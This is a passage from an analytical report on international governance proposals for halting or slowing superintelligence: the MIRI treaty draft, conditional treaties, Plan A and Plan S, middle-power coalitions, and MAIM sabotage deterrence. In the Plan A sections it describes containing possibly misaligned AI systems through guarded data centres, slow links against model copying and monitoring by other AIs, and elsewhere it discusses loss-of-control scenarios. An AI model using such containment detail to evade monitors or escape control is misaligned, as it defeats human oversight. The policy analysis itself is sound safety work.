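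The UN Security Council, which heard a briefing on AI in September, is the only body discussed here that could legally compel a country. Its binding resolutions apply to every UN member, and it can impose sanctions or authorise force. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the council could not act against the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, without that country's consent.

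A smaller group met in Paris on 9 November. Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The developers promised to have ways of shutting down the models they control, "including during training and internal use", whereas most of the rules discussed so far apply only at release. Britain and Japan signed, but the United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not. The declaration contains no deadline, inspector or penalty. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks means of enforcement.

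In July 2025, China proposed its own international body, a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, with much of the emphasis on giving developing countries access to AI. China therefore does not oppose international bodies in principle, but it may prefer one it hosts to one designed by American allies.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI safety, wants countries to act without waiting for an international agency. In its statement, the institute calls on every country to license AI development, halt recursive self-improvement and shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Countries wouldn't need American consent to start excluding companies. A ban in one small market would hardly matter to a frontier developer, but a ban across the European Union might, at least for models it wanted to sell.

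### How international agencies do on the four tests

An international agency could cover more developers than any national measure, but only if the United States and China both joined. Neither signed the September call or the Paris declaration. An agency of American allies, led by the United States, could still cover most of the leading companies and much of the chip supply. Without the United States, it would mostly govern countries that don't build frontier models.

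Timing is the worst problem. The UN panel and the testing network already exist, and they can warn governments and develop methods now. Even at the fastest pace governments have managed before, an agency with inspectors would take years to set up, and the dangerous systems may arrive sooner. Setting one up could still be useful if something else, such as a temporary halt, delayed those systems long enough.

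No existing AI body can force a company or a country to stop developing AI. The proposed agencies would rely on their members for enforcement, and those members would have to close their markets, withhold chips or ban private development. Doing so would require political will, and usually national laws, that are missing now.

An agency's greatest strength would be its durability. The IAEA has operated for almost 70 years, through the Cold War and many changes of government, and no company promise or executive order has lasted nearly as long. But members can still leave. The NPT lets a country withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are at stake, and a government that believed it was about to win the race to superintelligence might well decide that.

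## Treaties to halt or slow the most advanced AI

A treaty could commit the United States and China to stop dangerous training at home, which no inspection agency could make them do. But treaties bind governments, and private companies build frontier AI, so each government that signed would still need a legal way to stop its own companies. If that requires a new statute, the treaty would still depend on binding national law.

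### What a president could agree to alone

Most arms control treaties avoid this problem because they limit weapons that governments own. A president who agrees to scrap missiles can order the armed forces to do it. When an agreement covers private industry, Congress usually has to act too. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI agreement, cite the 1998 law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies and the Clean Air Act amendments that carried out the Montreal Protocol. The Senate had approved the chemical weapons treaty in April 1997, 18 months before Congress passed the 1998 law.

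Under the US Constitution, a president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to make a treaty. A president can also make an executive agreement without the Senate if it falls within the president's own powers or an existing statute allows it. Political promises, which have no legal force, need nobody's consent. None of these automatically gives officials power over a company. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that the president can't use an order to turn a treaty into domestic law if the treaty doesn't have that effect by itself.

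A president acting alone could therefore promise to:

- limit the government's own AI projects, including military ones;
- warn China about serious incidents and set up a hotline;
- let foreign inspectors into some federal sites;
- restrict chip exports to countries that stay outside the deal.

To promise that no American company will train a model above some limit, the president would have to rely on an untested emergency power, such as the Defense Production Act's power to allocate materials and facilities. That might work for a few months. Criminal penalties, a limit lasting years or a right for Chinese inspectors to enter a private data centre would almost certainly require an act of Congress.

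The government could also take over the AI companies, as a reader suggested in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A. It would then be limiting its own projects, as it does with missiles. But the president would probably need approval from Congress for a takeover too. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authorization from Congress.

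A full treaty therefore requires more from Congress than a national law would, because it needs two-thirds of the Senate and then, in most cases, a statute as well. But it would address the main objection to a national law, which is that China would carry on. Senators who would never vote to stop American companies alone might vote to stop everyone. People who favour a treaty have done little work on the legislation, a gap that *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a post on LessWrong, criticises.

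### The MIRI agreement

MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, would halt progress from the day it took effect, without requiring anyone to show that a particular model was dangerous. It treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those above 10^22. Developers have already trained dozens of models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download some of them, so the draft leaves existing models in use but bans further training of them above 10^23 FLOP.

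A developer planning a run between the two main limits would have to submit its code and data, use only methods on an approved list and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The agreement's technical staff could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. They could also exempt uses they considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

The research ban is the most intrusive part. It covers research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over hidden sites, and more efficient AI chips, but exempts specialised work such as drug discovery. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably just a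 few hundred are critical to frontier development.

Each country would have to pass laws to punish banned research. Such a law in the United States would face a free-speech challenge, and a treaty can't override the Constitution. The nearest precedent is the rule that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule was constitutional.

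The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council on which each has a veto, so neither could loosen the rules alone. The veto would also let either country block a surprise inspection of its own territory, because such inspections need the council's consensus. To make up for this, the draft lets both countries use their own intelligence services to look for cheating, and members would offer asylum to informants.

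Members would first use export controls and sanctions against a country that cheated or didn't join. As a last resort, the draft allows sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, and members would promise not to treat these as acts of aggression. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues concede that this is hard to enforce, since sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it left the nuclear treaty. The United States or China would probably be even harder to hold to this requirement.

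The route to the agreement starts with a joint declaration by the two countries' leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Next come secure lines between officials, confidential yearly reports on important systems and advance notice of large training runs. A president could do most of this without Congress, with some cooperation from the companies. Binding limits would come later, once both sides had tested ways to check them. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, has an awkward legal status, so it would declare itself bound by the agreement, as it has done with the nuclear treaty.

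Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't exist. They also list the drawbacks: countries would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their power to monitor researchers.

Another weakness has grown more serious since they wrote. In 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence just by running. They warned that once a model could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control what finished models did as well as what companies trained, which would require more invasive monitoring. AI is already speeding up that research, so an agreement signed next year would probably need those stricter controls from the start.

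### Why one country's pause buys so little time

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to reach the level at which the Americans stopped. Superintelligence could still be much further away, because nobody knows how far it is from today's frontier. The AI Futures Project estimates a gap of about a year, which also accounts for China's reliance on American models.

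Including China would help, but only for a time. If the United States and China stopped but left other countries unrestricted, Scher and colleagues think the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft therefore allows only members to own or run large numbers of AI chips. They expect most countries to join, partly for access to those chips and partly because both powers would press them to.

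### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

A government that doubts the danger may refuse an immediate halt but accept one that depends on evidence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes such a treaty. Companies could keep developing models above a compute threshold, but auditors would examine the models, each company's security and how it is run. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

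Several countries, including Britain, the United States and Japan, already have such institutes, so some of the work could begin before governments had settled the harder questions. But the American and British institutes have no power to stop a company. Legislators would have to give them that power, so this treaty too would require Congress to act. The United States would also have to accept that an international network could halt an American company.

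People who want a treaty disagree about which models it should cover. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some proposals add higher limits. One would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25. Most would revise the figures as training methods improved, with suggested intervals ranging from a couple of months to a year.

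The main weakness of a conditional pause is that somebody has to recognise the danger in time. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests of AI models are immature and that nobody can foresee every dangerous ability. A model can also pass a test for a dangerous ability without being dangerous, as Anthropic found with its biology tests. The institutes would therefore often have to decide on ambiguous results while a company and its government pressed them to let the work continue.

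The treaty could put the burden of proof on the developer, so that an unclear result meant stopping. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who proposed the lowest of the thresholds, favour this. Scher and colleagues would avoid the judgement altogether by setting the limit low enough to stop companies well before dangerous abilities appear, since they argue that nobody can predict when that will happen. Their approach is safer if the danger is close, but it gives up many more of AI's benefits if the danger is distant, which makes it harder to get governments to sign.

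### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let AI improve, but slowly and under joint supervision. In the group's scenario, a series of alarming incidents makes AI the main issue of the 2028 presidential election, and the United States and China make a deal in 2029. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The deal has to work between countries that expect each other to cheat. In the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides could audit. The group estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% for a secret project, the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but engineers could have it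 ready in one to two years.

Plan A sets a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be, rather than a fixed limit on training. The two countries would raise the ceiling together as they became confident that the next step was safe. By the mid-2030s, AI would match top human experts, and the two countries would hold it at that level while millions of AI systems worked on making superintelligence safe.

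Those systems might have bad goals themselves, so Plan A relies on containing them. They would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out over the network would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so governments would not allow one until they were very confident they could align it. The scenario puts that in 2040, but Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, thinks the world should wait until 2100 if necessary.

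The plan's most unusual rule is that companies must publish all their AI research. This would let outsiders check what the companies were doing and help dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so that no one could secretly pull ahead. A governing body would decide which published methods were too dangerous to use.

A commenter in an AI Futures Project discussion of the plan objected that someone might publish a method so efficient that anyone could build superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter proposed restricting advanced AI knowledge to vetted researchers, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Another reader replied that both governments could then use such a method in secret, so the deal would be no more stable. One of the plan's authors added that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether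 AI was safe. Openness still has the drawback that nobody can take back a method once it is public.

To enforce the deal, each country would be able to destroy the other's computing power if it caught the other cheating. The plan assumes that China would agree to this because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie, and because it also fears losing control of AI.

That same tie is a serious drawback for the United States. According to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, the American share of the world's computing power is projected to fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040 under the plan, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. If the deal broke down, China would be much better placed to win the race that followed. Forethought still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would raise the risk of Chinese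 dominance.

In practice, the US and Chinese governments have barely begun. According to the Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, they appear to be exploring guardrails, mainly to keep the most powerful models away from malicious users. Limiting their own companies would be a far bigger step.

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but doesn't expect governments to adopt it. In its announcement, the group calls the plan the "least bad" one it knows of. Even in the scenario, the deal comes "only in the nick of time". The timing may be worse in reality, because the fictional deal comes two years after the date by which Lifland, who co-wrote the plan, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers. The group says it would like something similar to happen sooner.

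Many critics reject the premise. In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee calls the scenario implausible because it assumes that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz accepts that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan, since it would require large sacrifices to avoid a danger they don't believe in.

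### An indefinite halt or a managed slowdown

*AI 2040* also describes Plan S, short for "Shut It All Down". Companies would stop training more capable models, and nobody would resume until there was strong agreement that it was safe. The MIRI agreement is a detailed version of the same idea.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen but doubts that it would work as written. He expects people who work with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks that probably nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that people who had spent years preparing for the next step would be unlikely to accept this. However, he thinks Plan A might produce evidence frightening enough to make world leaders switch to Plan S, which he believes has a chance.

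*AI 2040* takes Plan S seriously, and one of its authors wrote that the plan "might even be better than Plan A". Its main objection is that the deal would not last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran little more than two years after it took effect. Hidden chips and better training methods would also make a halt harder to police with each passing year.

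One author puts the chance that a deal would collapse or become badly weakened at roughly 35–40% within five years, with wide uncertainty. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance would be:

| Length of deal | Chance that it has collapsed or badly weakened |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 35–40% |
| 10 years | 58–64% |
| 25 years | 88–92% |

The constant rate is a simplification, since countries might get used to a deal that survived its first few years and become less likely to abandon it. But the calculation shows the reason for trying to get something out of each year. If the deal collapsed after three years, Plan A would have produced three years of safety research done with the help of better AI, while Plan S would have gained the time but produced much less research.

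Plan A needs about ten years. Assuming the same figures, its deal would more likely than not fail or badly weaken before the scenario reached superintelligence.

Supporters of a halt reply that a simple rule, such as "don't train more capable models", is easier to keep, and that governments have kept similar ones, such as bans on human cloning. Plan A requires regulators to decide repeatedly, for many companies, whether the next step is safe. One wrong decision could be fatal, and if the deal failed, AI systems close to the danger level would already exist. Plan A suggests that more capable AI might help to stabilise a deal, for example by improving verification, but acknowledges that it could do the opposite.

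People also disagree about what a long halt would be for. Scher and colleagues want it to last decades if necessary, so that alignment can become a mature science with years of successful results. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Some supporters of Plan S hope to use the time to make people more intelligent, so that a wiser generation could tackle the problem. A co-author of *AI 2040* replied that it was almost impossible to raise the whole world's intelligence that much within 30 years.

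The choice between Plan A and Plan S depends largely on whether AI systems of roughly human ability can do alignment research that people can trust. If they can, a halt that prevents their development wastes the most useful years of the deal. If they can't, Plan A adds risk to produce research that might be wrong, and its only benefit is time, which Plan S provides more safely.

### The computing power that builds up

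A deal that fails could leave the world in more danger than if nobody had signed it. Under Plan A, governments hold back new training methods but let companies keep building data centres. Forethought compares this extra computing power to dry tinder, because it would allow a much faster race if the deal collapsed.

Under the plan, as Forethought reads it, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion (very rapid recursive self-improvement) about five times faster. On that estimate, an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times faster (5 × 5) in 2033 than in 2030, and about 625 times faster in 2040.

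| When the deal breaks | Computing power compared with 2030 | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 times | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours |

A country that broke the deal would also have a public list of powerful methods that nobody had been allowed to use. The speed would make the deal less stable, since each side would know the other could win within days and might move first. The fivefold figure is an estimate of something that has never happened, so the last row especially is only an illustration.

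How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been anyway. Making an uncontrolled race faster changes little if it would almost certainly have killed everyone. But if the risk is about 10%, and a shortage of chips would have kept progress slow, the extra computing power could make things much worse.

Forethought leans towards the reverse policy, which is to stop building chips and let training methods improve slowly. Governments could switch to building more chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to make companies destroy data centres. The drawbacks are that new methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that smaller, cleverer models may reason in ways that people can't read. A contributor to *AI 2040* favours a similar version, with tight limits on the supply of chips, and thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years.

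Even a full halt may not avoid the problem. Plan S lets chip factories expand slowly, and a commenter on *AI 2040* argues that this could make the eventual restart so fast that the halt does more harm than good. The commenter would shrink the industry and ban research on more efficient chips. MIRI's draft bans that research but lets companies keep making chips. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, so that a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that monitoring would probably work well enough to make this unnecessary.

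### Treaties without the United States or China

Middle powers, such as Britain, Japan, India and the countries of the European Union, can't win a race to superintelligence but would share the consequences if someone else lost control of it. They could sign a treaty among themselves and use trade to press the superpowers to join.

Under one detailed design, the treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economy and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would just about meet both conditions. Members would stop selling AI hardware to countries outside the treaty and stop buying their AI services. They would also agree in advance which steps in AI research to forbid and the penalty for each, rising from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. Because all the members would act together, a superpower couldn't easily retaliate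 against any one of them. In extreme cases, the treaty would treat dangerous research as an armed attack and allow members to act in self-defence.

The hope is that the coalition would grow until one superpower found it worthwhile to join, leaving the other isolated. This is the only kind of treaty that needs nothing from the US government at the start, though its members would need laws of their own.

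The middle powers that supply chips and chipmaking equipment have a lot of leverage for their size. Forethought suggests they could threaten to sell to China instead of the United States, or demand kill switches on American data centres. The proposal aims to secure them access to American AI and protection from American dominance, not to stop superintelligence, but they could use the same leverage to demand limits on the most advanced AI.

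Members would suffer heavily for this, because their companies would lose American AI services and many of these countries rely on the United States for defence. The pressure would also become less effective as the danger grew. A government that believed it was a year away from superintelligence might accept a severe recession to get there first, so the coalition would have to form well before then. No such coalition exists yet. The closest thing is the September call by 20 national leaders, which didn't threaten sanctions.

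### Campaigns for a ban

Campaigners have tried to create the missing political will by appealing to legislators and the public. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed. MIRI's *Summary* presents its draft as an example of the kind of agreement that people making such calls have in mind.

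By December 2025, more than 100 members of Britain's Parliament, from both houses, had backed the campaign group ControlAI in asking for binding national rules on the most powerful AI systems. Some supporters wanted more, including Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, who urged the government to push for an international ban on superintelligence until people know how to contain it.

A parliament can push its government to propose a treaty, but it can't make the United States sign one. Britain would face the same legal problem as the United States, because ministers can ratify a treaty but only an act of Parliament can turn it into domestic law. The British campaign still has a useful target, because a British statute would directly cover Google DeepMind's work in London, whatever other countries did.

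Campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs led to treaties that reduced deaths and injuries, even though the United States, China and Russia never joined either. A superintelligence treaty without those three countries would not include the United States and China, the two countries most likely to build it.

### How treaties do on the four tests

A treaty led by the United States and China could cover every capable developer, which no other fallback so far could do. It would need both countries and enough control over chips to stop anyone else from catching up. A coalition of middle powers would at first cover hardly any frontier developers.

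A fixed limit such as MIRI's would take effect before a dangerous model existed, if governments signed in time. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty depends on tests that may miss the danger, and Plan A's imagined starting date of 2029 may be too late. Negotiations are slow even between governments that want a deal, and neither superpower is asking for one now.

A treaty depends on national laws and powers for its force. A US president could use emergency powers to begin a halt, but would almost certainly need Congress to sustain it if companies objected. Governments could enforce a treaty against other countries through sanctions and, under MIRI's draft, military force, but threatening a nuclear-armed superpower is dangerous and may not be credible.

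MIRI's proposed agreement has no expiry date and would keep its limits in place until the danger had passed, so its terms fully meet the test of duration. But a halt would last only as long as both the US and China preferred it to racing, and that preference would have to survive several changes of leader and each side's suspicion that the other was cheating.

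## Sabotage and deterrence between states

Countries that can't agree on a treaty could still hold each other back, without passing any laws, by threatening to sabotage any foreign AI project that frightens them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of this idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. The argument has four steps:

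1. A state sees a rival nearing superintelligence, or handing its AI research over entirely to AI systems.
2. The state decides that it can't accept the likely result. The rival might use superintelligence to invent weapons that defeat its nuclear deterrent, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
3. It threatens to disable the project, and takes milder steps first to show that it is serious. The options range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres.
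4. The rival expects to lose the project if it carries on, so it holds back or negotiates.

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a post on LessWrong, separates this argument's forecast from its recommendation, which someone could think reckless even if they accept the forecast. The forecast is that states will sabotage their rivals' projects whatever anyone advises. The recommendation is that governments should prepare to do this effectively, because a forced slowdown would give researchers more time to make AI safe and would stop one country from dominating the rest.

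MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, because it threatens to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to punish an attack afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could retaliate reliably or work out who had attacked them. The paper replies that MAIM relies on prevention, and successful sabotage stops a project even if nobody knows who did it.

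### What has to go right

The threat works only if a state can see the rival project, recognise the danger in time and disable the project without starting a war.

Rival states can easily see large data centres but have trouble seeing the progress made inside them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate this difficulty. China may have a good view of American work, since *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says it is almost certain that Chinese agents have penetrated every American frontier laboratory. But China might watch the decisive project closely and still not take it seriously. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

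Hendrycks and colleagues' main red line is "intelligence recursion", their term for AI systems doing AI research without human help. David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI treaty draft, objects that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion would take months to years under most projections, and that better monitoring would let states set earlier red lines.

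Even a slow recursion may have no obvious starting point. A country could add computing power and automate research gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a confrontation. Anthropic has found it hard to tell whether its own models have crossed its threshold for automated research, and a foreign intelligence service would have less evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. The United States has never specified how severe a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the grid. This argument is fair for deliberate attacks but weaker for AI research, where a company could cross the threshold through many small improvements without anyone deciding to.

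States could probably disable today's AI projects. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. But a government that feared sabotage would protect its projects better. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

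MAIM's proponents therefore advise governments not to harden their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should put data centres far from cities and military sites, and not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. The cybersecurity advice conflicts with other safety plans, because weak security that lets rivals see and disrupt a project also lets them steal the model.

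The last condition is that the victim doesn't respond with a wider war. States already launch cyberattacks on each other, but a missile strike on another country's civilian data centre would break radically with current practice. Such data centres also support ordinary businesses and the armed forces, so the victim might see the attack as broader than the attacker intended. Russia could be especially dangerous because it can't compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in that position might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

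They argue that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM, and that a known ladder of responses would make war less likely. That is plausible if governments would attempt sabotage anyway. But a government with attack plans ready also has more opportunity to act on a false alarm.

Military planning of this kind has already entered public debate. In September 2026 a former Obama administration official suggested that the United States consider strikes on Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). The official also wanted the country to begin preparing drills. The title of WinFuture's German report, *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026), shows how far the idea still is from accepted policy.

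Governments have some chance to discuss limits before a crisis. Washington reportedly planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China at a September summit (Stan 2026, *What the US-China AI talks are really about*). That is a narrower subject than which AI projects each side would not tolerate.

### Whether the threat would make a rival stop

A project might be worth continuing even if sabotage would probably destroy it. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and colleagues point out that a country would also lose the project by stopping voluntarily.

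Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 points and thinks sabotage would succeed nine times in ten. If a successful attack destroys only the project, racing is worth 10 points on average and stopping is worth zero. Stopping would be the better choice only if a successful attack did more than 11 points of extra damage. A harder attack could do that, but it would also make war more likely.

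*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* makes a related objection from game theory. It argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, so whatever strategies the two sides chose, at least one would gain by changing only its own. Uncertainty about each other's plans would make miscalculation more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help without stopping every project. A country that expects sabotage has to spend money and effort on protection, which slows its research. If rivals threaten only the riskiest methods, it also has a reason to choose safer ones. A country that ignored every warning would at least reveal its intentions. They also expect deterrence to lead to cooperation, because governments that fear sabotage would have a reason to accept inspections.

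Delaney gives rough probabilities for the case in which China tries to restrain the United States:

| What has to happen | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If both happen, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |
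| All three | About 25% |

The last figure is the product of the other three (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). The figures are one researcher's judgements, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is fairly likely. Six months is also a low bar for success. Restraint lasting years would depend on each side being able to check that the other wasn't secretly continuing.

Mowshowitz similarly notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* how many assumptions the scheme needs, though he calls MAIM a "highly not crazy proposal" if they hold. In Delaney's analysis, whether anyone should want MAIM to succeed depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much alignment would benefit from extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one that the United States dominated.

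### A national project that tries to stay ahead

MAIM is meant to keep any country from pulling too far ahead. A government could instead build a lead, hold its rivals back and use that lead to work on safety. This is Plan B in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* describes Plan B as a US-led coalition fighting China.

Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post that the group published before *AI 2040*, explains the strategy. The US government would aim for a lead of at least a year and build the most capable AI that people could still control. It would then use up the lead by having that AI work on alignment. It would cooperate with willing projects and sabotage the others, including Chinese ones.

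Sabotage would make the lead last longer. If a rival needs a time *L* to catch up at full speed, and sabotage removes a fraction *s* of its progress, the leader can stop for:

*T* = *L* / (1 − *s*)

With a one-year lead, sabotage that removed 30% of the rival's progress would give the leader about 17 months to work on alignment. Removing half would give it two years. A leader that needed ten years would have to remove 90% of the rival's progress for the whole decade, while the rival repaired the damage and protected its sites.

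The rival would also have strong reasons to fight back. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence partly because other countries would notice such a large effort and try to disable it.

In the Plan B scenario, the president forms an American-led coalition and declares that no rival may reach superintelligence first. The government brings all American frontier AI development into one project under the president's control. Cyberattacks on data centres and chip factories then escalate to physical strikes. By 2031, analysts expect China to reach superintelligence before the end of the year. The president can either go to war or hand control to AI systems that are already broadly superhuman and hope they are aligned. The scenario recommends refusing both and looking for a better plan.

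A deal would be harder to reach by then. Marsh thinks it would probably also be harder to verify, after years of chip production in an adversarial climate. Marsh also thinks the negotiators would have less reliable information and more at stake.

Another fear about Plan B is that a government would carry out the sabotage without the slowdown. Any government that wants to win has a reason to sabotage its rivals, but the safety work would require it to hold back just when victory looks close. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to slow down unilaterally. Without the slowdown, Plan B would become an ordinary race with a higher risk of war.

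*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests some protection against this. A government project would continually assess whether it was on track to control systems smarter than people, and would keep the option of abandoning rapid development. These rules are sensible, but the people applying them would answer to a president who had set up the project to beat China.

Supporters of a stronger American position can argue that it would help diplomacy, because China would have more reason to accept a deal if it expected to lose the race. Marsh takes this seriously but warns that the United States might then see less need to offer a deal. Plan B would also concentrate power, since officials could cite national security to keep the best models to themselves. The plan still depends partly on Congress, because the president would probably need its approval to take over the companies.

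### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A, the same group's proposed treaty, also relies on the threat of destruction, but both countries would agree to it in advance. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would place its new data centres where the other could destroy them if the deal broke down. In the scenario, some American data centres end up in Mongolia, which borders China (discussed with two of the plan's authors on the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*).

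Each country could also hold kill switches for the other's chips, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group. If the deal collapsed, for example because one country cheated, both would lose the computing power they had added since it began.

| | MAIM without a deal | Mutually assured compute destruction |
|---|---|---|
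| What sets it off | A state decides that a rival is too close to superintelligence | The deal breaks down |
| How states know | Mostly spying at first | Agreed inspections |
| What is destroyed | The rival's project | Both sides' newer chips |
| What it needs first | The ability to carry out sabotage | A treaty and control over new chips |

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals. Mutually assured compute destruction relies on this vulnerability by design. Because the targets would be known and isolated, destroying them should be less likely to start a war than a surprise attack on a country's home territory.

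If it worked, this arrangement would remove much of the extra computing power, or "dry tinder", that Forethought worries would speed up a race after a deal collapsed. But almost all of that computing power would have to be destroyed. On Forethought's reading of the plan, the world would have 10,000 times as much computing power in 2040 as in 2030. If 1% survived, that would still be 100 times the 2030 amount, enough to shorten a year-long intelligence explosion to about two weeks. The better training methods published in the meantime would also survive.

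Both sides would also have to trust the mechanism. A false alarm could wipe out a large part of the world's computing power, and a country that found a way to protect its own chips could destroy its rival's and win.

### Projects that don't seek dominance

A company could cause extinction without trying to dominate anyone. It might build superintelligence to sell its services and then lose control of it.

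MAIM could cover such a project if the red line is a dangerous activity rather than a hostile intention. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an intelligence recursion should alarm even a country's allies, because a loss of control would harm them too. On this view, a state would have grounds to act against a purely commercial recursion.

But it would act only if its leaders believed in the danger. A government that worried about defeat but not misalignment might rather copy a foreign company's methods than stop the company's work. Delaney points out that China's fear of losing its power depends on the gap between the two countries, so China would have less to fear if its AI stayed nearly as good.

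This leaves a gap in the protection MAIM offers against extinction. Suppose American and Chinese companies stayed a month apart until they reached superintelligence. Neither government would see the other nearing dominance, so both might hold off on sabotage, yet either company could lose control of its AI. Fear of a rival's victory could even push both sides to go faster. To prevent this, governments would have to fear superintelligence itself, including their own. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably also accept limits on its own projects in exchange for an American slowdown.

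### How sabotage and deterrence do on the four tests

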